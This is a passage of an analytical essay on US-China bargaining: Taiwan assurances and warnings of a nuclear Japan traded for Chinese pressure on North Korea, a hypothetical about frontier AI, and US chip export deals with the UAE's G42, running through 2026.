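The arrangement survived North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. China had suspended oil exports to North Korea in September, but this did not prevent the test, and China received twenty minutes' notice of it. It called the test "blatant", one of its harshest rebukes of Pyongyang, and voted for UN sanctions once the draft no longer authorised force. Its large state banks reportedly cut off North Korean transactions by the end of October. A few days before the test, news had broken that Bush was blocking a Pentagon-endorsed sale of 66 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. He wanted Chinese help on North Korea and Iran, but he was also worried about Taiwan's internal politics.

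### A quiet exchange, 2009–17

Taiwan's voters replaced Chen in 2008 with Ma Ying-jeou, whom Beijing trusted to oppose independence. China no longer needed public statements from Washington, and Luo thinks it settled for American non-interference. There is little evidence of such a quiet exchange. In March 2012 President Hu Jintao asked Obama to respect China's "core interests", without naming Taiwan, and offered closer coordination on North Korea. After a summit in 2013, a Chinese official hinted to a US Defense Department counterpart that Taiwan and North Korea could be linked. The Obama administration announced no new arms sales to Taiwan from late 2011 until December 2015, and never publicly explained the gap.

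China's pressure on North Korea is much better documented. After the third nuclear test, in February 2013, Beijing summoned the North Korean ambassador, voted for new sanctions and closed the account that North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank held at the Bank of China. It also published a detailed list of goods with possible military uses that its companies could no longer export to North Korea. In 2014 Xi Jinping broke with custom by visiting Seoul before Pyongyang.

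In January 2016 Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose party leans towards independence. Within days the United States sent envoys to Taipei and Beijing to stress continued stability, though Luo has only circumstantial evidence that this reassured Chinese leaders. North Korea tested nuclear weapons twice that year. China voted for mandatory inspections of all cargo entering or leaving North Korea, which it had long resisted, and accepted a yearly cap on the North Korean coal it bought. Its coal imports from North Korea fell sharply in 2017.

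Donald Trump almost upset the arrangement before taking office. In December 2016 he took a call from Tsai, and then asked on television why the "One China" policy should bind the United States without a deal on other matters, such as trade. In February 2017 he told Xi that he would honour the policy. In late April he turned down a second call with Tsai and explicitly linked the decision to North Korea, telling Reuters that Xi was helping there and that he did not want to cause Xi difficulty.

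China then applied its heaviest pressure. In August it backed a ban on North Korea's main exports. In September, after the sixth nuclear test, it voted to cut North Korea's oil supplies by 30 per cent and ban joint ventures with the country, then ordered those in China to close within 120 days. It suspended tourism to North Korea shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in November. American officials had also warned Beijing that a North Korean bomb could lead Japan to build one, so Taiwan was not the only inducement.

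### Retaliation from 2018

At the end of 2017 the Trump administration classed China as a "strategic competitor". In 2018 a new American law encouraged official visits to Taiwan, the government approved technology for Taiwan's submarines, and the US Navy began publicising its passages through the Taiwan Strait. After years of rebuffing North Korean requests for a meeting, Xi received Kim Jong Un three times between March and June. In June 2019 he made his first visit to North Korea as China's leader, where he spoke of its "legitimate security concerns". That summer Washington approved the sale of tanks and 66 F-16s to Taiwan, the same number of F-16s that Bush had refused to sell in 2006. By May 2020 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was praising North Korea's "positive steps" and blaming the United States for the deadlock.

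Luo counts this as condoning and thinks Beijing at first hoped to draw Washington back into an exchange. China moved to shielding North Korea during the presidency of Joe Biden, who said four times between August 2021 and September 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan. He said it for the third time on 23 May 2022, and three days later China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened sanctions on North Korea after a surge of missile tests. It was China's first veto on the issue since UN sanctions began in 2006. A former South Korean diplomat told Luo that when Seoul asked Beijing to restrain Pyongyang, a very senior Chinese official replied that South Korea must "stop talking about Taiwan".

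China did not need to veto the resolution, because Russia's veto alone would have blocked it. China could have protected North Korea by abstaining. It instead opposed the United States openly, which suggests that the quarrel with Washington was at least part of its motive. The timing of the veto, three days after Biden's remark, is weaker evidence, because governments usually negotiate such drafts for weeks and Beijing may have decided long before.

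China's support for North Korea then cooled as Biden grew more careful about Taiwan. In November 2022 he reaffirmed the One China policy to Xi, and he stopped saying that the US had a duty to defend Taiwan. In September 2023 Beijing sent only a vice premier to a North Korean military parade. After Taiwan's election in January 2024, Biden said that he did not support independence. In March China abstained from the vote to renew the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, leaving Russia to veto it alone. In May China joined Japan and South Korea in reaffirming the goal of a Korea without nuclear weapons.

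In a 2007 report, a Chinese arms control association close to the foreign ministry suggested that a nuclear-armed North Korea could tie down American forces during a war over Taiwan. In the China Focus interview *The Taiwan-North Korea Dynamic*, Luo calls this the most important connection that Chinese sources now draw between the two issues. If Beijing has come to value North Korea in this way, restraining Pyongyang would weaken China's position over Taiwan, and Beijing would want greater American assurances in return.

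### Rival explanations

Luo considers whether China pressed North Korea only because it feared an American attack on its neighbour. The danger of war was greatest in 1994, when the Clinton administration had a detailed plan and, by its own defence officials' account, came close to using it. Yet China did far more in the following decade, when one of its leading Korea specialists, Zhang Liangui, judged that the United States was too busy in Iraq and Afghanistan to attack North Korea as well. This is good evidence against fear as an explanation for the whole record, but the argument is weaker for 2017, when Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and Chinese pressure peaked. Luo attributes that pressure to the tough line China had already taken while Obama was president. The sanctions of 2016 support this view, but the earlier tough line cannot easily explain why China went so much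 further in 2017.

Another explanation is that China, which joined the NPT only in 1992, gradually accepted international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons. That would explain the change between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not the reversal after 2018 or China's refusal in 2010 to back stricter rules on leaving the treaty.

The most serious rival explanation is the general state of relations between Washington and Beijing, which could explain both American policy on Taiwan and Chinese policy on North Korea. Luo replies that China's policy on North Korea has often diverged from the state of those relations. China pressed North Korea between 2013 and 2017 while its rivalry with the United States was growing, and kept its distance from Pyongyang in 2023–24 while the Pentagon was calling China its main military challenge. Luo also cites the pressure of 1993–94 to show that China could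 cooperate despite bad relations, but by Luo's own account that pressure began after the Seattle summit had improved them. In 2018, relations over trade, military strategy and Taiwan all worsened within months of each other, so nobody can say which made Beijing change course.

Some analysts think instead that Beijing courts Pyongyang to avoid losing influence there. Luo accepts that China may have feared exclusion in 2018, when Trump was about to meet Kim. But that fear does not explain China's 2022 veto, because American talks with North Korea had stalled by then. Competition with Russia does not explain China's behavior in 2024, because Beijing did not rush to match Moscow's growing support for Pyongyang. Luo also rejects the idea that China was bargaining over trade or the South China Sea. Disputes in that sea grew worse between 2009 and 2016 while China backed new sanctions on North Korea,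 and China's protection of North Korea peaked in 2022, after the trade war had settled down.

### The coding and the awkward years

The levels of assurance and cooperation are Luo's own judgements, and some are hard to accept. The stated rule is that a high level of assurance excludes major weapons platforms. Yet the "high" class in Luo's *Appendices for "A Plum for a Peach?"* (2026) includes a $6.5 billion package in 2008 with Apache attack helicopters, a $6.4 billion package in 2010 with Black Hawk helicopters and minehunting ships, and $5.9 billion of F-16 upgrades and support in 2011. A $75 million contract in February 2024 to plan a data-link upgrade is only "medium", apparently because Washington announced more than two sales that year. On this scale, a few large sales count as more reassuring to Beijing than many small ones, which may be true but needs evidence from Beijing.

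Some evidence does suggest a link between U.S. arms sales to Taiwan and China's help on North Korea. After a sale of more than $6 billion, apparently the one in 2010, Shen Dingli, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that if the United States armed Taiwan it could not expect China's help on North Korea, because "Everything is connected." He is quoted in a paper published by the Washington Institute.

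This matters most for 2009–12, when China was lenient towards North Korea even though Luo rates American assurance as high. China softened its response to the 2009 nuclear test. In 2010 it blocked international condemnation of North Korea for sinking a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, and for shelling a South Korean island. It received the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, three times in 2010 and 2011. Luo explains that China wanted a smooth succession from Kim to his son, and hoped that the son would reform the economy and eventually disarm. That is plausible, but it relies on a reason from outside the theory to explain the years that do not fit. If the 2010 arms sale counts as a breach of assurance, as Shen's remark implies, linkage can explain China's leniency without that additional reason. But then American assurance was not steadily high from 2009 to 2017, and the account of that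 phase needs rewriting.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Trump avoided a second call with Tsai because China was already helping, and Bush blocked the F-16s partly to keep Chinese help. Luo concedes in a note that China's declining cooperation after 2018 may have given Washington less reason to hold back on Taiwan. This does not refute linkage, since each side responds to the other in a real exchange, but it makes it harder to say how much pressure China would apply in return for a given American assurance.

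### Trump's words on Taiwan and China's silence in 2026

Events after Luo's main period offer a further test. China's official account of the Xi–Kim summit in September 2025 was the first to leave out the denuclearisation of Korea. China also left it out of a policy paper on nonproliferation that November, and out of its account of Xi's meeting with the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in January 2026, although Lee had asked for help. In December 2025 the United States approved $11 billion of arms for Taiwan.

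Washington then changed its tone. Visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he was "not looking to have somebody go independent", and he held back another Taiwan arms package worth $14 billion. The Korea Times editorial *China must commit to NK denuclearization* (2026) quotes his claim that he and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. A Chinese spokesman did not confirm this when reporters asked. Xi went to Pyongyang in June, and ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026) noted that the two countries' state media had devoted thousands of words to the visit without mentioning the North's nuclear weapons. At the start of December Kim made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years, and the Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China* reported that the subject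 again went unmentioned.

China's silence about North Korea's nuclear weapons does not amount to accepting them. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) reports a senior South Korean official's view that recognising the weapons would not serve Beijing's interests. The official pointed to a joint declaration in November in which China, the United States and Russia affirmed their commitment to preventing nuclear proliferation. *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* (Chen, 2026) suggests that one reason for the silence is that pressure on Pyongyang would probably only sour relations.

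It is also doubtful that Beijing had received much assurance. Trump called the $14 billion package "a very good negotiating chip", which meant he might still approve it. The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call* reports that Xi, at the White House on 24 September, asked Trump to say he would "oppose" Taiwan independence, a word Jiang had sought from Bush in 2002. The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said afterwards that policy had not changed (The Straits Times' *US policy on Taiwan unchanged after Xi's visit*). In early December Trump was still saying only that he would make a decision on the arms, according to World Journal's *對台140億美元軍售案 川普：將作出決定*. Some of the delay in supplying Taiwan may not be a concession, since analysts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suspect that American factories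 cannot make the weapons fast enough.

It is also unclear whether Washington was asking for pressure on North Korea in return. Its 2025 and 2026 security strategies dropped the goal of denuclearising North Korea. Buckley and Chang Chien report in *Diplomatic gambit* that in September Trump wanted Beijing to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Luo warns against mixing other disputes into the exchange, because each side then fears that a concession on one will go unrewarded on another. By late 2026 the two presidents were discussing Taiwan alongside Iran, trade, chip controls and AI.

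The year's events expose a weakness in Luo's argument, though they do not refute it. The theory depends on how much assurance Beijing perceives, and outsiders judge that largely from Beijing's own conduct. If every Chinese refusal is taken to show that the assurance was too weak, no refusal could count against the theory. A fairer test would specify beforehand how much assurance is enough. If Trump adopted Xi's wording and cancelled the arms package, and China still did nothing about North Korea, linkage over Taiwan would no longer explain Chinese policy.

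Competition with Russia explained China's behaviour poorly in 2024 but explains it better now. Kim grew close to Moscow by supplying arms and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and the Hindustan Times' *Economic cooperation, nuclear weapons and shift from Russia* reports analysts' view that he now wants a safety net for when that war ends. Xi is using this opening to rebuild Chinese influence while playing down differences over the nuclear programme, according to CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026), though analysts doubt that closer ties will give Beijing more leverage. Raising the nuclear issue would hinder Xi's effort to rebuild influence, whatever Washington did about Taiwan.

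### What the pressure did to North Korea's programme

All six of North Korea's nuclear tests took place between October 2006 and September 2017, during the two phases when Luo finds China trading restraint for assurance. North Korea tested none between 2018 and 2024, when China was mostly condoning or shielding it. This does not mean that Chinese pressure provoked the tests or that Chinese protection ended them, since North Korea tested when it had a device to test. But an American official who judged the exchange by China's votes and statements would have thought it was going well while North Korea was becoming a nuclear power.

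Chinese pressure has helped get North Korea to accept inspections and talks, but not to give up its nuclear weapons. It contributed to the inspections of 1993, the talks of 2003, and the Leap Day Agreement of February 2012, a short-lived deal between the United States and North Korea that China worked hard to secure. China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's official trade in 2025, the Hindustan Times reports, but it has limited its pressure because it fears that cutting off trade would bring down the regime and spread disorder across the border. It had compulsory cargo inspections removed from the 2006 sanctions, weakened the inspection clauses again in 2009, and was still buying North Korean coal in 2016, in breach of the rules.

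China also had nothing to offer North Korea in exchange for giving up the bomb. West Germany gave up its nuclear option because American forces protected it, but China has never promised to defend North Korea with its nuclear weapons, probably for fear of being dragged into a war. The China specialist Yun Sun writes that Chinese analysts widely doubt that North Korea would disarm even for a peace treaty with the United States.

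Luo answers that North Korea's arsenal would have grown faster and become more dangerous if China had refused to cooperate. The stopped chemical shipments and the export bans make that believable, but nobody can measure the difference. If success means stopping the programme, American use of Taiwan fell well short of the three-in-seven success rate needed to break even on the illustrative figures used earlier. The result looks better if success means slowing the programme or keeping China from protecting it.

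Luo's own proposal is less demanding. Washington and Beijing would keep denuclearisation as a distant goal and seek a halt to North Korean nuclear and long-range missile tests in return for fewer American exercises with South Korea. China would strictly enforce export bans and press Pyongyang to revise its 2022 law authorising preemptive nuclear strikes. The United States would consistently repeat its One China commitments, tie arms sales to the size of the Chinese military threat, and notify Beijing of sales in advance without consulting it. Both sides could see tests, exercises and arms deliveries, and could quickly undo their concessions if the other cheated.

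A test freeze would leave North Korea's weapons programme in place. South Africa accepted such a freeze in 1977, but it kept its programme and went on to build bombs. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and the same 2022 law declares its nuclear status irreversible. China would also have to secure restraint from a government it cannot command. Kim Jong Un could end a freeze with as little warning as his father gave Beijing before the 2006 nuclear test, which was twenty minutes.

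## The threat of a nuclear-armed Japan, 2003–2017

American officials sought China's help against North Korea by offering assurances about Taiwan, but also by arguing that Japan might build nuclear weapons too if China failed to stop the North Korean programme. China was again the intermediary and North Korea the target state, but Washington was now appealing to a Chinese fear. Peter Brookes, in the Heritage Foundation's *Why Japan is so concerned* (2006), wrote that arguably nothing alarmed China more than a remilitarised Japan, especially one acting outside its American alliance.

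The warning could be a prediction that Japan might decide on its own to build the bomb, or a threat that the United States would allow or encourage it to do so. A prediction can work even if Washington would hate the result, because Washington does not have to do anything, but a threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would follow through.

### From the "Japan card" to Tillerson's interviews

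The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who did not speak for the US government, put the threat most plainly in *The Japan Card* (Washington Post, January 2003). He argued that the American plan to isolate North Korea was failing because South Korea and China would not join in, and China supplied nearly all of the North's energy and 40 per cent of its food. He wanted Washington to tell Beijing that unless it helped put pressure on North Korea, the United States would "endorse any Japanese attempt to create a nuclear deterrent of its own" and look favourably on a Japanese request for American nuclear missiles in the meantime.

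A commentary in The Japan Times (2013) summarises the account in President Bush's memoir. At Bush's Texas ranch in October 2002, Jiang Zemin told him that North Korea was Bush's problem, not his. In January 2003 Bush told Jiang that Washington could not hold Japan back from building a bomb if the North Korean programme went on. In February he warned that he would consider a military strike if diplomacy failed. The Southeast Missourian reported that Vice President Dick Cheney said on television in March that a nuclear North Korea would probably start an arms race and might force Japan to reconsider the nuclear question, which was not in China's interest.

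Others made the threat that Bush and Cheney had left out. Senator John McCain said the United States should allow Japan to develop nuclear weapons. In a May editorial, The Washington Times (2003) urged Bush to decide whether to use "this implied threat to China as a diplomatic tool".

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, revived the idea. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice flew to Tokyo and promised that the United States would answer any North Korean attack on Japan with massive retaliation, nuclear if necessary. Krauthammer thought she was wrong to try to keep Japan from seeking its own bomb. In a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *Nuclear Japan would be best way to contain North Korea*, he wrote that Japan had only to consider going nuclear to "concentrate China's mind". The American Spectator's *Nuclear Japan* proposed a threat disguised as a prediction, with the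 State Department publicly discouraging Japan from going nuclear while blocking any UN sanctions against it.

Vice President Joe Biden returned to the prediction in a June 2016 television interview, reported by The Japan Times (2016). He described urging Xi Jinping to use his influence on North Korea, and said that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight". The Japanese government denied having either the intention or the ability to do so, according to NK News' *Biden warns Xi Japan could go nuclear*. Boston Global Forum's *Biden warns Xi about Japan's nuclear potential* (2016) recounts that Biden had also told Xi that the United States would move up its missile defences. Washington could take that step itself, and China had long opposed it.

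Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first secretary of state, came closest to making an official threat in two interviews on his way to Beijing in March 2017. *Playing the Japan Nuclear Card* (2017), by Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, reproduces both. At the border between the two Koreas, Fox News asked Tillerson whether he ruled out the "nuclearization of the Peninsula", and he replied that "nothing has been taken off the table". Fox News did not mention Japan, and the question could have been about returning American nuclear weapons to South Korea, from which the United States had withdrawn them in 1991.

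On the flight to Beijing, a reporter from the Independent Journal Review asked Tillerson about Japan. He answered that American policy had not changed, and that Japan would have no need for nuclear weapons if Korea had none. But he added that circumstances could evolve until "for mutual deterrence reasons, we might have to consider that". The word "we" made the decision at least partly American, which moved the statement from prediction towards threat.

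Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist in Washington, told The Japan Times (2017) that this looked like a new position compared with Bush's warnings. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, attributed it to inexperience and poor staff work, and thought it had no further significance. As a candidate, Trump had lent the position some credibility by saying that the United States might be better off if Japan had nuclear weapons to face North Korea's. As president, however, he had told Japan that the United States supported it "100 percent".

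### What the warning had to change

Even if Beijing fully believed the warning, it might do nothing, because pressing North Korea would help only if it made a Japanese bomb less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that pressing North Korea would do China 4 units of harm, that a nuclear Japan would do it 40, and that Chinese pressure has a 30 per cent chance of ending the North Korean programme. Suppose also that Beijing sees a 15 per cent chance of Japan building the bomb if the programme continues and a 5 per cent chance if it ends. Pressing North Korea would then reduce the expected harm from a Japanese bomb by 0.3 × 0.10 × 40, or 1.2 units. That is less than the 4 units of harm from applying the pressure, so China would need other reasons to act.

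An American threat to help Japan might raise Japan's chance of getting the bomb from 15 per cent to 45. Pressing North Korea would then be worth 0.3 × 0.40 × 40, or 4.8, and China should act. But if Beijing thinks there is only an even chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the 45 per cent becomes 30 and pressing is worth 3. It is also worth only 3 if Beijing fully believes the threat but thinks Japan would still have a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb after North Korea stopped. The threat therefore works only if Beijing believes that Washington would help Japan if China refused and hold Japan back if China complied.

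### Hayes's objections

Hayes called Tillerson's move "strategically unsound" and "vacuous". It was an attempt at compellence, which is harder than deterrence, especially when the threat is ambiguous. Krauthammer had at least said what he wanted from China. Tillerson never publicly said what China had to do or by when, though Hayes assumed he was clearer in private. Observers would conclude that he wanted China to make North Korea disarm, but a threat to unleash American allies would affect every other dispute between the United States and China. If the threat worked once, Washington could use it again for its next demand.

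China's leaders did not need an American secretary of state to tell them that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might build nuclear weapons. Hayes also doubted that China could do what Washington wanted. It could invade North Korea, organise a coup there or cut off its oil and food, but any of these could lead to war.

Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the United States. Robyn Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, argued in early 2003 that there was "no Japan card for Washington to play". In *Korea in the Vortex*, Lim pointed out that Washington had worked hard to keep the bomb from South Korea and Taiwan, and that Beijing knew a nuclear Japan would be just as unwelcome to the Americans. This is a strong objection to the threat but a weaker one to the prediction, since Japan might build nuclear weapons against American wishes.

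According to Hayes, Japan would need hundreds of nuclear weapons, perhaps thousands, some of them on submarines, for a stable balance with China, and building them would take years. Hayes adds that if South Korea also had the bomb, missiles could cross the sea between Korea and Japan in ten minutes or less, leaving leaders almost no time to check a warning. Taiwan might also revive its nuclear programme, and China's response could bring it into direct conflict with the United States. Tanter (2017), in *Donald Trump's Japanese and South Korean Nuclear Threat to China*, adds that the American alliances in East Asia rest on Japan and South Korea accepting American nuclear protection, which they would need less if they had their own weapons.

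Hayes's most damaging objection is that the threat could make China value a nuclear North Korea more. If Beijing expected nuclear-armed American allies nearby, North Korea's weapons would help it by distracting the United States, and North Korea would be the first target in a nuclear war. China had also long valued American influence as a restraint on Japan. Once Washington offered to lift that restraint, Beijing had less reason to cooperate with the United States on anything. In terms of the figures above, the threat makes both pressing North Korea and refusing to press it worse for China.

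### Japan's capacity and its intentions

Hayes concedes that Tillerson's statement had some credibility, largely because Japan has space rockets, a large stock of separated plutonium and an advanced industrial base. The physicist Frank von Hippel, quoted in China-US Focus, estimates that the plutonium would be enough for 1,000 weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said that Japan should keep its nuclear fuel cycle as a "technical deterrent". According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan has made clear since the 1950s that it reserves the right to develop an arsenal and will keep the capacity to do so.

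This is the best reply to Hayes, because the prediction could be credible even if the threat was not. Japan could act without American help, so Beijing could believe the prediction without believing that Washington would act against American interests. The prediction may also have been news to Beijing. Chinese leaders knew that Japan could build a bomb, but they relied on the United States to discourage it, and Bush was telling them that this might fail.

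The prediction was much weaker on Japan's intentions. The Congressional Research Service (2008) found a strong consensus, in Japan and among those who study it, that Japan would not pursue nuclear weapons in the short to medium term. It also described many obstacles to turning a civilian programme into a military one, so Biden exaggerated when he said "overnight". Hughes (2008), a scholar of Japanese security and not the State Department analyst of 1963, found that Japan's leaders had responded to new dangers by strengthening their alliance with the United States and their commitment to nonproliferation treaties.

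The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that Japanese security officials, even those who doubt American protection, can imagine no scenario in which having nuclear weapons would benefit Japan. The group had an interest in this conclusion because it was campaigning for a change in American nuclear policy that opponents argued might push Japan towards the bomb. But Hughes and the Congressional Research Service support the conclusion.

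A more accurate warning was available in May 2003, when a commentary in The Japan Times argued that North Korea was driving Japan towards missile defence, which most Japanese would vastly prefer to nuclear weapons. Beijing also disliked that prospect, because missile defences might nullify its small nuclear arsenal.

Rice's promise in 2006 also weakened Washington's warning, because it made a Japanese bomb less likely and so gave Beijing less reason to worry. Withholding such promises would have made the warning more convincing, but it would have risked bringing about the bomb that Washington had spent decades trying to prevent.

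### Whether the warnings moved Beijing

China did more about North Korea soon after Bush's warning about Japan. It supported referring North Korea to the Security Council, and within months it briefly cut off North Korea's oil and the Six-Party Talks began. Pacific Forum's record confirms that Bush telephoned Jiang in January and February, as his memoir implies. The evidence for what he said about Japan is his own account, in which China did nothing until he raised the possibility of a strike on North Korea.

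Bush may have been wrong about what changed China's policy. The two warnings came only a month apart, so the one about Japan may have taken time to have an effect. His administration was still publicly insisting on a diplomatic solution for North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Talks Tough on N. Korea and Iraq*, though it was visibly preparing for war with Iraq. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Beijing's bargaining over Taiwan could also explain the change.

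The evidence from 2017 is no clearer. Tillerson spoke months before China put its heaviest pressure on North Korea, and that pressure had been building since 2016. Between his remarks and the heaviest pressure, North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, which may also explain why China acted. Trump's assurances on Taiwan and his threats of force are other possible causes.

Japan's own behaviour may have had more effect on China than anything Washington said about Japan. After North Korea fired seven missiles in July 2006, Tokyo suggested that it might strike first to stop another attack. China, which had been opposing a tough Japanese resolution at the UN, quickly sent a senior delegation to Pyongyang, and Brookes attributes the visit to Tokyo's suggestion. But Tokyo had hinted at military strikes rather than nuclear weapons, and the visit achieved little, since North Korea tested its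 first bomb three months later.

*A Plum for a Peach?* finds that China's fear of a Japanese bomb is real but has not produced consistent pressure on North Korea. If that fear drove Chinese policy, China should have pressed harder whenever the danger grew. China vetoed new sanctions in 2022 after supporting them in 2017, though Japan had much the same technical capacity in both years. In August 2025 the blog ktemoc (2025) reposted a news story about renewed talk in Japan of relying less on American protection and building nuclear weapons. The story also reported that up to 75 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own. Weeks later, China left denuclearisation out of its account of the Xi–Kim summit. As the Los Angeles Times' *Should Nukes Bloom in Asia?* suggested in 2005, Beijing may fear a North Korean collapse more than a Japanese bomb, partly because a collapse might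 bring American forces to its border.

### A hypothetical AI version

In a hypothetical case, a small country allied with China is using Chinese-run data centres to build a frontier AI model that Washington considers dangerous. Washington tells Beijing that unless it makes its ally stop, the United States will help Japan build its own frontier AI by supplying engineers, more chips and a copy of a leading American model.

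This threat would be easier to believe than Tillerson's, at least for chips. American companies make money by selling them abroad, so Washington would give up little by carrying it out. But for the same reason, Beijing would expect Japan to get the chips anyway. If Beijing thinks Japan has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the frontier if China refuses and a 90 per cent chance if it complies, China would gain almost nothing by restraining its ally. Washington's long record of keeping its allies from getting nuclear weapons made its promise to restrain them believable and its threat doubtful, whereas with AI the threat would probably be believable and the promise doubtful.

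The threat would work better if it concerned something Washington was already visibly refusing to share, such as the weights of its best models (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Japan would have to accept that its access depended on China's conduct, and it might well object. Predicting that Japan would reach the frontier without American help would avoid this problem. But Japan has commercial reasons to develop AI, so Beijing might doubt that Japan's decision depended on what a small third country did.

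Carrying out the threat could also defeat its purpose if Washington's aim was to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, because Washington would be spreading them itself. A government can stop shipping chips, but it cannot take back a model once another country has copied it, and each new copy gives thieves another target. Beijing might respond by speeding up its own programme, or by protecting its ally's model as a counterweight to Japan's.

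China might also be unable to comply. If the ally had already copied the model to its own computers, China could not stop the ally's work by closing the data centres. Washington would need to make its demand before the model was copied, and to ask for something that China controls and outsiders can check, such as ending the ally's access to particular data centres by a set date.

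## Chip supply in exchange for limits on China's access to computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips away from Chinese developers, and it needs other countries' help. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan make the chips or the machines that produce them. Smugglers can route a shipment through almost any port, and a data centre in Malaysia can rent computing power to a customer in Shanghai. The United States is the asking state, China's frontier AI work is the target, and the intermediaries are the countries that could sell, pass on or rent out the technology. Unlike China, which has an ally's influence over North Korea, these intermediaries can influence Chinese laboratories only by refusing to supply them.

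### Who controls the supply

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines from a few suppliers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Winter-Levy (2024) judged in *The AI Export Dilemma* that Chinese plants were producing too few advanced chips even for China's own needs, and that Beijing was therefore unlikely to supply countries that Washington turned away.

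American law also covers many goods made abroad. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a foreign-made item can require an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip plant does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, enforces the rule well beyond AI. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

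Washington can therefore offer a government chip licences in exchange for limiting China's access to computing power, or threaten to regulate its companies directly if it refuses. The threat is fairly credible because carrying it out taklittle more than a new regulation. Doing so damages goodwill, however, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that using the foreign direct product rule broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

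### G42 and the Emirati chip deals

G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls it. In 2023 American officials feared that G42, which used Huawei equipment and had many Chinese partners, would let American technology leak to China. That autumn the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to the UAE, which allowed American officials to delay G42's plans.

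In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Its investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

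This was a fairly clear exchange, since Washington wanted G42 to cut its Chinese ties, G42 wanted American chips, and a partner such as Microsoft could check whether the Huawei servers had been removed. But G42 had mostly bought from Chinese technology companies and invested in them, so cutting those ties did little to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. For Washington, the exchange mainly lowered the risk that chips sent to Abu Dhabi would end up serving China.

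G42 made its concessions before it received most of what it wanted. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker the Microsoft deal but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Microsoft and the Emiratis were frustrated as they waited for licences.

In May 2025 President Trump offered far more, announcing a partnership under which the UAE would build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emiratis promised to match their spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. A parallel Saudi deal involved more than $80 billion of investment between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Two months later, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that officials were still working out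 the security measures. Delivery again lagged. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, 7 per cent of the number announced for a single year, and as many for the Saudi company Humain.

The UAE gained wider access to American chips in July 2026, after it had joined the American and Israeli war against Iran. It had carried out dozens of air strikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted as the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Washington moved the country into an export category made up mainly of close allies, and let its government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The UAE is the only country in that category outside the multilateral export control regimes,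 according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* adds that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status.

Security ties were central to this episode, but they concerned Iran. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the war, US-UAE trade, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's work on export controls as reasons for the change. Washington could have offered these chips in exchange for further limits on China, but it used them partly to reward help in the war. Luo's warning against mixing other disputes into an exchange applies here too.

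Private interests may also have influenced the decision to supply the chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company. If the investment did influence the decision, the episode is a poor guide to what the United States could obtain by offering chips to a government without such ties.

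Washington kept some leverage by limiting G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to 270 days of licence-free access, ending on 6 April 2027. By that date they must become American companies or apply to stay on the approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. Washington could then regulate G42 as a domestic company and would have less need to bargain with Abu Dhabi over its conduct.

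### Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines

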